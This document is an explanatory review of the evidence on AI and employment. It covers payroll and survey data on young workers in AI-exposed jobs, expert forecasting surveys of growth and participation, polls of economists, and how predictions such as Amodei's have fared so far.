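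Norwegian records show almost no gap in employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026) report that between October 2022 and February 2026, private-sector employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed.

### Why national statistics look calm

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for AI's effects across the American labour market. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise either. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after computers or the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's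 release. Gimbel and colleagues compare their method to a fire alarm that might miss a small stove fire but would detect a house fire.

The gap in the payroll data is small by this standard. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the workers in the sample, and about 57% of them had exposed jobs in 2022. A shortfall of 21 for every 100 of those jobs is at most about 1.2% of all workers, spread over three and a half years. The Yale result and the payroll study are therefore compatible, and neither is good evidence against the other.

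Government surveys raise doubts about the size of the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of this to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Even so, it is safer to apply the 19% figure to the firms in their sample, especially in white-collar industries, than to the whole country.

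Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested whether AI began to keep new graduates out of work in 2026. They used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when this group's unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The rate didn't jump compared with the previous four summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

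This makes a sudden collapse in 2026 unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a slow decline. If AI had been reducing hiring since 2023, most of the summers used for comparison would already have been affected. The measures also differ, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a less exposed occupation isn't unemployed but does add to the gap in the payroll study.

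A November report from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the organisation RAISE US gives a much larger number. It found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 path, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). About 700,000 of these jobs have disappeared since April 2023. Employers would have had to add the other 800,000 or so since then to reach the old trend, so those jobs are "missing" only if that trend would otherwise have continued. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

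### Interest rates, the pandemic and the starting date

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Many firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. In a review for Brookings, the economist Jed Kolko describes research by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, but the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does.

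Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by allowing for other differences between occupations. The table shows how much worse employment of 22-to-25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth:

| Differences allowed for | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
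| Share of workers with degrees | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change the result, but this test isn't conclusive. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The timing is stronger evidence against interest rates as the cause, because the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also changes little, so the end of the technology hiring boom can't be the whole explanation.

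Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. But it isn't clear that the education adjustment is right. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so adjusting for education removes the effect of anything else that has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at much of what people learn for a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range. A poor market for graduates can't explain everything, because even among occupations where few people have degrees, the most exposed ones lost young workers.

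The size of the decline also depends on the starting date. Compared with the least exposed jobs, the most exposed ones gained about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when many office workers could work from home, and have since lost about 30. A chart that starts in mid-2020 therefore shows a 30-point fall that began more than two years before ChatGPT. Starting in 2018–2019 gives a fall of about 17 points, and starting in November 2022 gives about 18. These two figures are close because the pandemic gains had disappeared by late 2022. The further fall since then counts against the idea that exposed jobs are merely returning to normal, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT started the decline, which was already under way.

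### Exposure, actual use and pay

Some researchers rank occupations by how much people use AI in them, which can give a different order from ranking them by exposure. Kolko notes that several clerical jobs are high on exposure but low on use. The payroll study includes a rough check that compares states by how much they use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but the states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

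*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, uses Claude usage records for 321 occupations. Edlich and Slok found that real wage growth since 2023 has been 6.7% lower in the occupations with the highest use, but they found no effect on employment. This is nearly the opposite of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, which was a large gap in young people's employment and little difference in pay. J. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also reported in 2026 that employment was lagging in exposed industries while wages weren't falling.

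Part of the difference may be that Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations, where a decline among the youngest workers would hardly show. Their largest wage effect, a 24.3% decline, is for service workers, but AI has spread fastest in office work, so something else may have slowed service workers' pay. The payroll study's wage evidence is limited too, because it covers only base salaries and would miss cuts to bonuses or share awards.

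### Why AI would affect only the young

In Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again*, the economics writer Noah Smith objected to the first version of the payroll study because of the age pattern. A software company that needs fewer programmers might stop hiring 22-year-olds, but Smith saw no reason for it to hire more 40-year-olds at the same time. He suspected that researchers who look at enough groups will always find one that is doing badly, and can then blame AI. He also thought wages should have fallen if employers wanted fewer workers.

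The authors argue that AI replaces one kind of knowledge and makes another more valuable. Young workers mostly have what they learned from courses and textbooks, which AI has also learned. Experienced workers know things nobody has written down, such as how to handle a difficult client or which parts of an old program are fragile, and AI makes that knowledge more useful. The economist Joshua Gans offered a similar explanation soon after the study came out, and Smith added it to his post.

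This explanation is easy to come up with after seeing the result, so the 2026 revision tests it. Young people's employment did grow more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that depend on practice. After allowing for education, the pattern for experienced workers holds, but the pattern for young people does not.

The updates are stronger evidence than the theory against Smith's suspicion that the researchers had picked out an unlucky group. If the researchers had found the gap by chance in August 2025, it would probably have shrunk as new data came in, but it grew. The revision also used five other exposure measures, as Smith had wanted, and all showed a decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs. Middle-aged workers in exposed jobs haven't done especially well. Employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in those jobs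 grew by about 10%, much like employment in other jobs, so AI may not have affected them yet.

The authors suggest that wages may be slow to adjust. None of this identifies the cause, and Brynjolfsson seemed to accept that when he told Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

### What employers say about layoffs

Kolko considers companies' statements blaming layoffs on AI weak evidence, although they seem to offer the direct evidence that statistics lack. Investors and boards keep asking executives how they will save money with AI, which gives them a reason to credit AI for decisions they would have made anyway. Blaming AI is also more flattering than admitting that they hired too many people after the pandemic. Fairlie and Wu quote Marc Andreessen, who argues that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in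 AI companies, so he has his own reasons to play down job losses.

Even an honest executive may not know how many people the company would have employed without AI. If AI mainly leads employers to hire fewer beginners, most of its effect will never appear in layoff announcements, because employers don't announce the hires they decide not to make. A count of layoffs blamed on AI could therefore overstate the layoffs AI caused and still miss most of the jobs lost to it. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found signs of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

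Official monthly figures, by contrast, count jobs reliably but don't record why the number changed. In *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out that if the technology sector loses 57,000 jobs in a year, that doesn't mean AI has replaced 57,000 programmers. Some of the lost jobs may not have been in programming.

### How researchers' choices affect the answer

Before the August 2026 revision, Kolko judged the research inconclusive overall and called claims of harm to particular groups "premature". He also warned that people who write about AI and jobs can easily see AI as a threat to their own work, which may influence how they read the evidence.

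Even a single study can leave readers with different impressions. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, used several exposure ratings to compare unemployment in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Kolko summarized the study as finding that unemployment rose less in the more exposed jobs. Smith reported that three of the five ratings showed no detectable difference and that the other two showed unemployment 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points higher among exposed workers.

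An experiment on a different subject shows how far results can vary even when everyone has the same data. The sociologist Nate Breznau and colleagues had dozens of research teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes, and reported the results in 2022. Some teams found that it did, some found the opposite, and many found no clear effect. Breznau and colleagues found that the researchers' expertise and expectations explained little of this variation. But when the economist George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the experiment, they found that teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects on support for social programmes than teams that opposed it.

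That doesn't show that anyone's opinion of AI has biased the employment studies. But economists who study AI and jobs have just as many choices, including which exposure rating to use, which ages to compare, which start date to use and which other factors to adjust for. In the payroll study, one reasonable choice about education halves the gap from 18 points to 9. A result that several teams reach with different data should therefore count for more than any one team's estimate, however large its sample.

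### Evidence that could identify the cause

If AI is the cause, employers that give it entry-level work should cut their hiring of young people more than similar employers that don't. The Danish study found no such difference, but it covered only chatbots and only the period up to 2024. Researchers can't repeat the test with the American payroll data because ADP removes employers' names, so they can't match employers to records of AI use. The most helpful study would compare employers that got AI earlier or later for reasons unrelated to their business, such as a regulator's delay. Otherwise, fast-growing firms might both adopt AI and hire more people, which would hide any jobs AI replaced.

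If employers are cutting back because of what they expect from AI, hiring should fall even where nobody uses AI yet, and it should recover if AI falls short of their expectations. If high interest rates are the cause, the gap should narrow some time after borrowing gets cheaper, but so far it has widened. If remote work is the cause, the gap should appear mainly in jobs that people can do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find it in other jobs, though Fairlie and Wu found some link between remote work and graduates' unemployment in 2026.

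Disrupted schooling would leave a different pattern over time than AI would. People who missed schooling during the pandemic should keep struggling as they reach their late twenties, while later graduates should do better. If AI is replacing beginners, each new group of 22-year-olds should have at least as much trouble as the last, and people should do better once they have some experience.

Even if AI is reducing hiring at the firms in the payroll data, young people may be finding similar work in hospitals, schools or new companies that the data hardly cover. To find out, economists would need frequent records from every employer in the country, with each worker's age and occupation.

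## Surveys that ask experts for numbers

People who agree on what employment records show can still expect very different things in 2030 or 2050. Published forecasts cover different outcomes and periods, but researchers can ask everyone the same question in a survey. When Karger and colleagues did this, most of the spread disappeared, and every group's median forecast for US growth in the late 2020s was 2.4% or 2.5% a year. Respondents still disagreed a good deal in ways the medians don't show, and researchers dispute where that disagreement comes from.

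### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. About half of the AI experts worked at companies that build or apply leading models, and the rest at policy organisations. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

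Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI's abilities by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take that person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory.

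AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios cover only what AI can do, so participants had to judge how quickly people would use it. They then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both overall and under each scenario.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The economists thought it more likely than not that AI would be doing at least a week's programming work by 2030, so an expected stall in AI doesn't explain why they forecast ordinary growth.

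### What the groups expect

The table shows the median forecasts for yearly GDP growth and labour-force participation:

| Group | Growth, late 2020s | Growth, late 2040s | Growth, late 2040s, if rapid | Participation, 2050 | Participation, 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
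| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even the AI experts' 5.3% growth is far below the 18% that Korinek and Suh get from full automation. The economists' 3.5% is below the US average of about 4.1% between 1951 and 1973. Still, growth at that 3.5% rate would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than under the economists' overall forecast.

In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In line with these reasons, they expected people to use generative AI in 10.1% of work hours in 2030, or in 24.2% if progress is rapid. The second figure implies very slow adoption, because AI outperforms people at most tasks in the rapid scenario, although hours of "assisted" work may leave out work that AI does on its own.

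Economists' forecasts for total factor productivity are easier to compare with the calculations based on task lists. The median economist expected productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in the late 2020s and 1.5% in the late 2040s. Both figures are about 0.4 points above the US Congressional Budget Office's forecasts. If AI accounts for the whole difference, the median economist's estimate of its effect is in the middle of the OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 points and well above Acemoglu's 0.07.

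GDP growth also understates the effects economists expect from rapid AI progress. They expected output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, faster than GDP at 3.5%, probably because fewer people would be working. They put unemployment at only 6% in 2050, so most of the fall in employment would come from lower labor force participation.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They compare the economists' forecasts of labor force participation, which are 55.0% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. The gap of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million adults, gives 11 million people, which they round down. The method assumes that AI has no effect on participation in the slow scenario. But the CBO expects participation of about 62%, almost three points above the economists' forecast for slow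 progress. If 62% is the right figure for a world without AI, the loss would be about 19 million. The economists' lower forecast may instead reflect something other than AI, such as a faster decline in participation among older workers.

The groups differ more about which jobs will shrink. White-collar workers now make up 20.4% of the US labour force. Under rapid AI progress, economists expected that share to be about the same in 2050, while AI experts expected 18% and superforecasters 16%. Economists' predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. This weakens the case for treating exposure as a forecast of job losses, though many other things affect whether an occupation grows.

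Economists and the public made similar forecasts but favored different policies. Among the public, 57.1% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with only 13.7% of economists, who preferred retraining for displaced workers (71.8%). Whether someone supports drastic measures therefore doesn't show how large a change they expect.

Some participants expected very fast growth. Karger and colleagues report that many of the fifth with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before then. Others doubted that GDP would still be a useful measure after so much change, or even that the United States would still exist.

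### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, concluded from the published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, forecasters would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI will be able to do. Growth models give this view some support, since Korinek and Suh's model produces growth of about 2% with slow automation and 18% with full automation.

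Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. If Cunningham is right, a few more years of watching AI improve should settle much of the argument, but economists could still disagree about growth even after AI passes every test if Karger and colleagues are right.

To separate the two kinds of disagreement, the survey team used a method that they illustrate with two invented forecasters:

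| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A and B disagree mainly about how likely rapid AI progress is. Their overall forecasts are 1.6 percentage points apart. If B gave rapid progress a 40% chance, as A does, B's forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing about two-thirds of the gap.

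Each of them is also uncertain. A doesn't know whether rapid progress will happen, and both allow for growth somewhat above or below their central figure in either case. To include this uncertainty, imagine picking one of the two at random and then drawing a growth rate from that person's beliefs. Over many draws, the growth rates will spread out around an average. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance from that average, and the method divides it into four parts. The same calculation for the real economists gives a very different result:

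| Source of variance in 2030 growth | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, whatever AI can do. This is reasonable, since a recession or a war could easily move growth by a point or two. The rest is disagreement between economists, almost all of it about growth within a given AI scenario. By this measure, economists disagree over 50 times as much about AI's effect on growth as about how capable AI will become.

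Squaring the distances exaggerates the contrast, though. Disagreement about consequences typically puts an economist's growth forecast about 0.6 percentage points from the average, and disagreement about AI puts it about 0.08 points away, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

Working backwards from the published shares also shows why the second number is so small. Economists' probabilities for rapid progress typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, and growth is about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise, so this disagreement typically moves a growth forecast only about 0.08 points from the average. Even if one economist were certain of rapid progress and another certain it wouldn't happen, that difference would separate their forecasts by only about one point.

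If economists thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the same differences in probability would put their forecasts 0.8 points from the average, and Cunningham's explanation would fit better. It may well fit the published forecasts, several of which come from people who think full automation would bring growth of 18% or more. The survey included few people with such views.

Still, the survey is evidence against the strong version of Cunningham's claim, that economists and the builders of explosive-growth models disagree only about how good AI will get. If that were true, supposing very good AI should have brought their forecasts much closer together. But when asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.3% in the late 2020s, and a quarter expected 2.9% or less. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because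 it asked about AI that surpasses people at most tasks rather than all of them, and the growth models' results depend heavily on the last few tasks.

### How much the merged scenarios hide

Karger and colleagues asked economists for a full range of possible outcomes only overall and under rapid progress, so their calculation had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress therefore count as agreeing about AI, and any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about the economy. This biases the result against Cunningham's view, because economists differed far more about the likelihood of the slow scenario than of the rapid one. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

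The published answers allow a rough estimate of the bias. Median forecasts for growth in the late 2020s were 2.0% under slow AI progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. An economist who is fairly sceptical about AI and gives the three scenarios probabilities of 60%, 33% and 7% would forecast overall growth of 2.29%. A more optimistic economist who gives them 17%, 63% and 20% would forecast 2.64%. Both use the same growth rates for each scenario, so the 0.35-point difference comes entirely from their views about AI.

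By comparison, the middle half of economists' forecasts spans 0.7 percentage points within the slow scenario, 0.8 within the moderate one and 1.6 within the rapid one. Those figures did not require any merging. In terms of variance, disagreement about AI would account for roughly 2% of the total instead of 0.3%, and disagreement about its consequences would account for about 14% instead of 16%. Disagreement about consequences would still be the larger source of the spread, by between two and three to one in percentage points, but disagreement about AI would no longer be negligible.

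The scenarios are also vague. Each one combines programming, research, creative work and robotics, and two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine different capabilities, one barely meeting the description and the other far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because the written reasons were fairly consistent. People who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is still a problem if they departed from the descriptions to different degrees.

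The results for 2050 have a further weakness, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Economists who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about how it will develop over the following 20 years, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about its consequences too. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios makes up 39.7% of the variance in economists' forecasts of labour-force participation in 2050, compared with 11.6% for 2030.

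### The most extreme forecasts

Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few very high answers wouldn't dominate the variance. A person who expects 30% growth under rapid progress therefore counts as expecting 10%. The cap doesn't affect the medians, and it makes little difference to economists' forecasts for 2030. It matters more for AI experts, whose disagreement with economists Cunningham was trying to explain, because some of them forecast growth well above 10%.

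The team also excluded mathematically inconsistent answers, which made up 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question. For example, someone might give rapid progress a high probability and expect it to change growth a lot, but give only a narrow range for growth overall. No forecast for the other scenarios could make those answers consistent. Excluding them is hard to avoid, but it probably removes some of the people whose forecasts depend most on the rapid-progress scenario.

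Participants may also have stuck too closely to the historical data that the survey's interface displayed prominently, as Karger and colleagues suggest. A chart showing decades of growth between 2% and 4% can make a forecast of 15% look absurd. But forecasters usually do better when they start from the historical record. Showing the charts to a random half of participants would reveal how much the charts affect forecasts.

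### Who answered, and when

The team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. The researchers kept the 121 who met their criteria. The low response is understandable because the survey took a working day, but people willing to spend that long on it may think differently about AI from those who weren't. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and region hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how interested people already were in AI.

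The team invited Nobel laureates, highly ranked authors and every member of a prominent panel of American economists. Almost all declined, leaving two usable responses. The results therefore provide little evidence about the views of the economists whom journalists quote most.

A second survey gives some idea of how much the sample mattered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. The February 2026 survey included a shorter version of the questions from Karger and colleagues. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey. (The 14% given earlier is a mean, which a few high answers pull up.) The median among AI experts was 23%, compared with 15% in the original.

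The growth forecasts differed much less. The median economist in both samples expected 2.5% growth in the late 2020s. For the late 2040s, the panel's median was 3.0%, compared with 2.5% in the other sample. Under rapid progress, it was 4.0%, compared with 3.5%. This is consistent with views about AI having little effect on economists' growth forecasts, but the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind, because the two samples contain different people. The panel's economists may have expected more from AI all along.

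The panel can eventually separate those explanations because it surveys the same experts repeatedly. A wave published in June repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel also finds more disagreement than Karger and colleagues do. In its first report, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. People may disagree more about how good AI will be in five years than about GDP, because everyone forecasting GDP starts from the same long record.

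The main survey is somewhat dated. By late 2026, AI agents could often do a day's programming work, which is close to what the slow scenario describes for 2030. Most of the change in mathematicians' outlook also came after February. An economist answering today would probably give the slow scenario a probability below 38.6%. If the survey's results are a guide, this shift would raise the growth forecast by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

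Many economists seem to take large changes more seriously in public. In July, hundreds of them signed an open letter warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that institutions must act now, Newsday reported. But signers didn't have to state a probability, so an economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and forecasts 2.5% growth could sign without contradiction. The number of signatures also can't show what share of economists agree, because nobody counts those who read the letter and didn't sign.

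### Polls that ask for agreement

Most surveys of economists ask whether they agree with a statement, which takes minutes to answer instead of hours. The best known are by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which has a panel of prominent American economists that Karger and colleagues tried to recruit. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that 41 of the 45 members answered when the centre asked about AI and jobs in May 2026.

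The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* first asked economists whether they agreed that AI will substantially increase unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Weighted by the economists' confidence, almost two-thirds of the answers were "uncertain", 25% disagreed and 9% agreed. But 51% agreed that AI would hurt the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, while 13% disagreed. On education, 69% expected AI to make the returns much more uncertain.

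These answers are more compatible than they seem, because an economist could expect a great deal of harm to workers without predicting higher unemployment. In comments published by the Clark Center, Erik Hurst of Chicago Booth pointed out that technologies that displace workers have historically lowered labor force participation rather than raised unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought lower participation was the more likely result. José Scheinkman of Columbia expected the outcome to depend on the country, with lower pay where wages can fall and more people out of work where they can't.

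The poll may be consistent with the numerical survey, in which the median economist forecast unemployment of 5% in both 2030 and 2050. The pooled forecasts for 2050 have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of about 3 points, so 8% unemployment is well within what these economists consider possible. Someone who forecasts 5% but fears 8% could easily choose "uncertain" in a poll. Even so, a reporter could cite the poll to show that economists don't know what will happen, or the survey to show that they expect little change.

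The word "substantial" is also ambiguous. Two economists who both accept Goldman Sachs's central forecast, a rise in unemployment of about half a point, could give opposite answers, one because that is about a million people and the other because unemployment often moves that much in an ordinary year. Nobody can later score their answers, whereas a forecast of 5% can be compared with the actual figure.

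Repeating the same wording at least lets readers follow opinion over time. The Clark Center also used the statements about high-skilled earnings and education in another round, along with one about income inequality. In a 2025 round that Karger and colleagues describe, most economists agreed that AI would raise productivity but weren't sure by how much. Respondents to the newer poll were likewise confident about the direction of the effect but unsure of its size.

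In an older European poll, from May 2023, most economists on a panel run by two research networks expected AI to raise global growth to between 4% and 6% a year, compared with an average of 4% in recent decades. Most also expected no effect on employment in rich countries (CfM-CEPR, 2023). The 4% to 6% category covers everything from almost no effect to an extra two percentage points a year, which is most of the distance between Acemoglu's forecast and the more optimistic ones from banks and consultancies. Economists who chose that category may therefore have disagreed substantially about the size of the effect.

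The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) collected the views and predictions of 16 leading economists in June. Interviews like these can explain an economist's reasoning better than a poll can. But 16 prominent people are not a representative sample of the profession, and changing three or four of the names could turn a majority into a minority. The interviews also overlap with other sources. Acemoglu and David Autor, for instance, were among the 16 and sit on the Clark Center's panel, so a reader who reads both sources may count the same opinions twice.

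### Two dates for the same event

Forecasts by AI researchers can change greatly with the wording of the question. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

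An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do, so slow adoption can't explain the gap. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and which job would be among the last to be automated. That may have brought difficult cases to mind. "Every task" is more abstract, and respondents may picture the kinds of tasks that AI researchers use as tests.

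Both dates are medians from the same survey, and neither wording is obviously fairer. Karger and colleagues mention only 2047 when they summarise the work. The choice matters a lot for growth forecasts because Korinek and Suh's model requires a date for full automation. Explosive growth could arrive during the careers of people now starting work if that date is 2047, but almost none of today's workers would live to see it if the date is 2116.

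Karger and colleagues avoid some of this problem by asking about GDP and participation, which official statisticians will measure the same way however the question is worded. But their scenarios are as open to wording effects as any description of future AI. Describing rapid progress as a list of occupations machines can do, instead of a list of impressive tasks, might lower the 14%. It might also raise the 3.5%, because participants would find it harder to imagine people still doing most of the work.

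## Public predictions by prominent people and how earlier ones turned out

Most people hear predictions about AI and jobs from executives and famous academics, not from surveys. These predictions rarely come with a probability, and people who repeat them often leave out the dates and hedges. Some of the deadlines have now passed, so a few of the predictions can be checked.

### Amodei's warning and its later versions

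In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. He gave no probability. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, described mass unemployment alongside 10% growth as one "very possible" scenario in his mind. According to CNN (2025), the phrase "white-collar bloodbath", often attributed to Amodei, was Axios's description of his warning.

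Amodei reworded the forecast in a January 2026 essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs over one to five years. "Will" is stronger than "could", but a disrupted job doesn't necessarily disappear. Fortune (2026) nevertheless summarised the prediction as half of the jobs being eliminated. The new forecast also moved the end of the five-year period from May 2030 to January 2031.

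By May 2026, Dario Amodei sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive.

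Whether that saves jobs depends on demand. The firm needs as many workers as before if customers buy ten times as much, but only a fifth of them if customers buy twice as much. Amodei warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could leave too little time to adjust. In June he went further and said that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out plans for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level, and said it was difficult to forecast confidently which would happen.

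The May 2025 warning can't be proved wrong until May 2030, but the early end of its time range has passed. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. To reach 10% by the deadline, it would have to rise by 5.8 points, or roughly 10 million people, in just under four years. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had been eliminating a net total of about 16,000 US jobs a month. Job losses would have to average about 13 times that. This is possible, since unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the 2008 financial crisis, but it would be a sharp break from what has happened so far.

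In the model built by Anthropic's own economists, unemployment reaches 10% by 2030 only in the extreme scenario. Brown (2026) points out in *How AI might reshape the economy* that AI does nearly a third of the economy's work in that scenario. The model leaves out recessions and the further layoffs that would follow if displaced workers spent less, so unemployment could also reach 10% with less capable AI than the scenario assumes.

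The first half of the warning, about entry-level white-collar jobs, is harder to judge because no official statistic counts them. The nearest measure is probably the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 11% in three and a half years. Irwin and Brown suggest that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. If so, the warning could prove closer to right about entry-level jobs than about unemployment.

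In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had not had a significant impact on the US labour market. He didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei. McCrory's forecast counts against the early part of Amodei's range, but it extends only to mid-2027. Unemployment could stay low until then and still reach 10% by 2030.

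### Altman, Dimon and two sceptics

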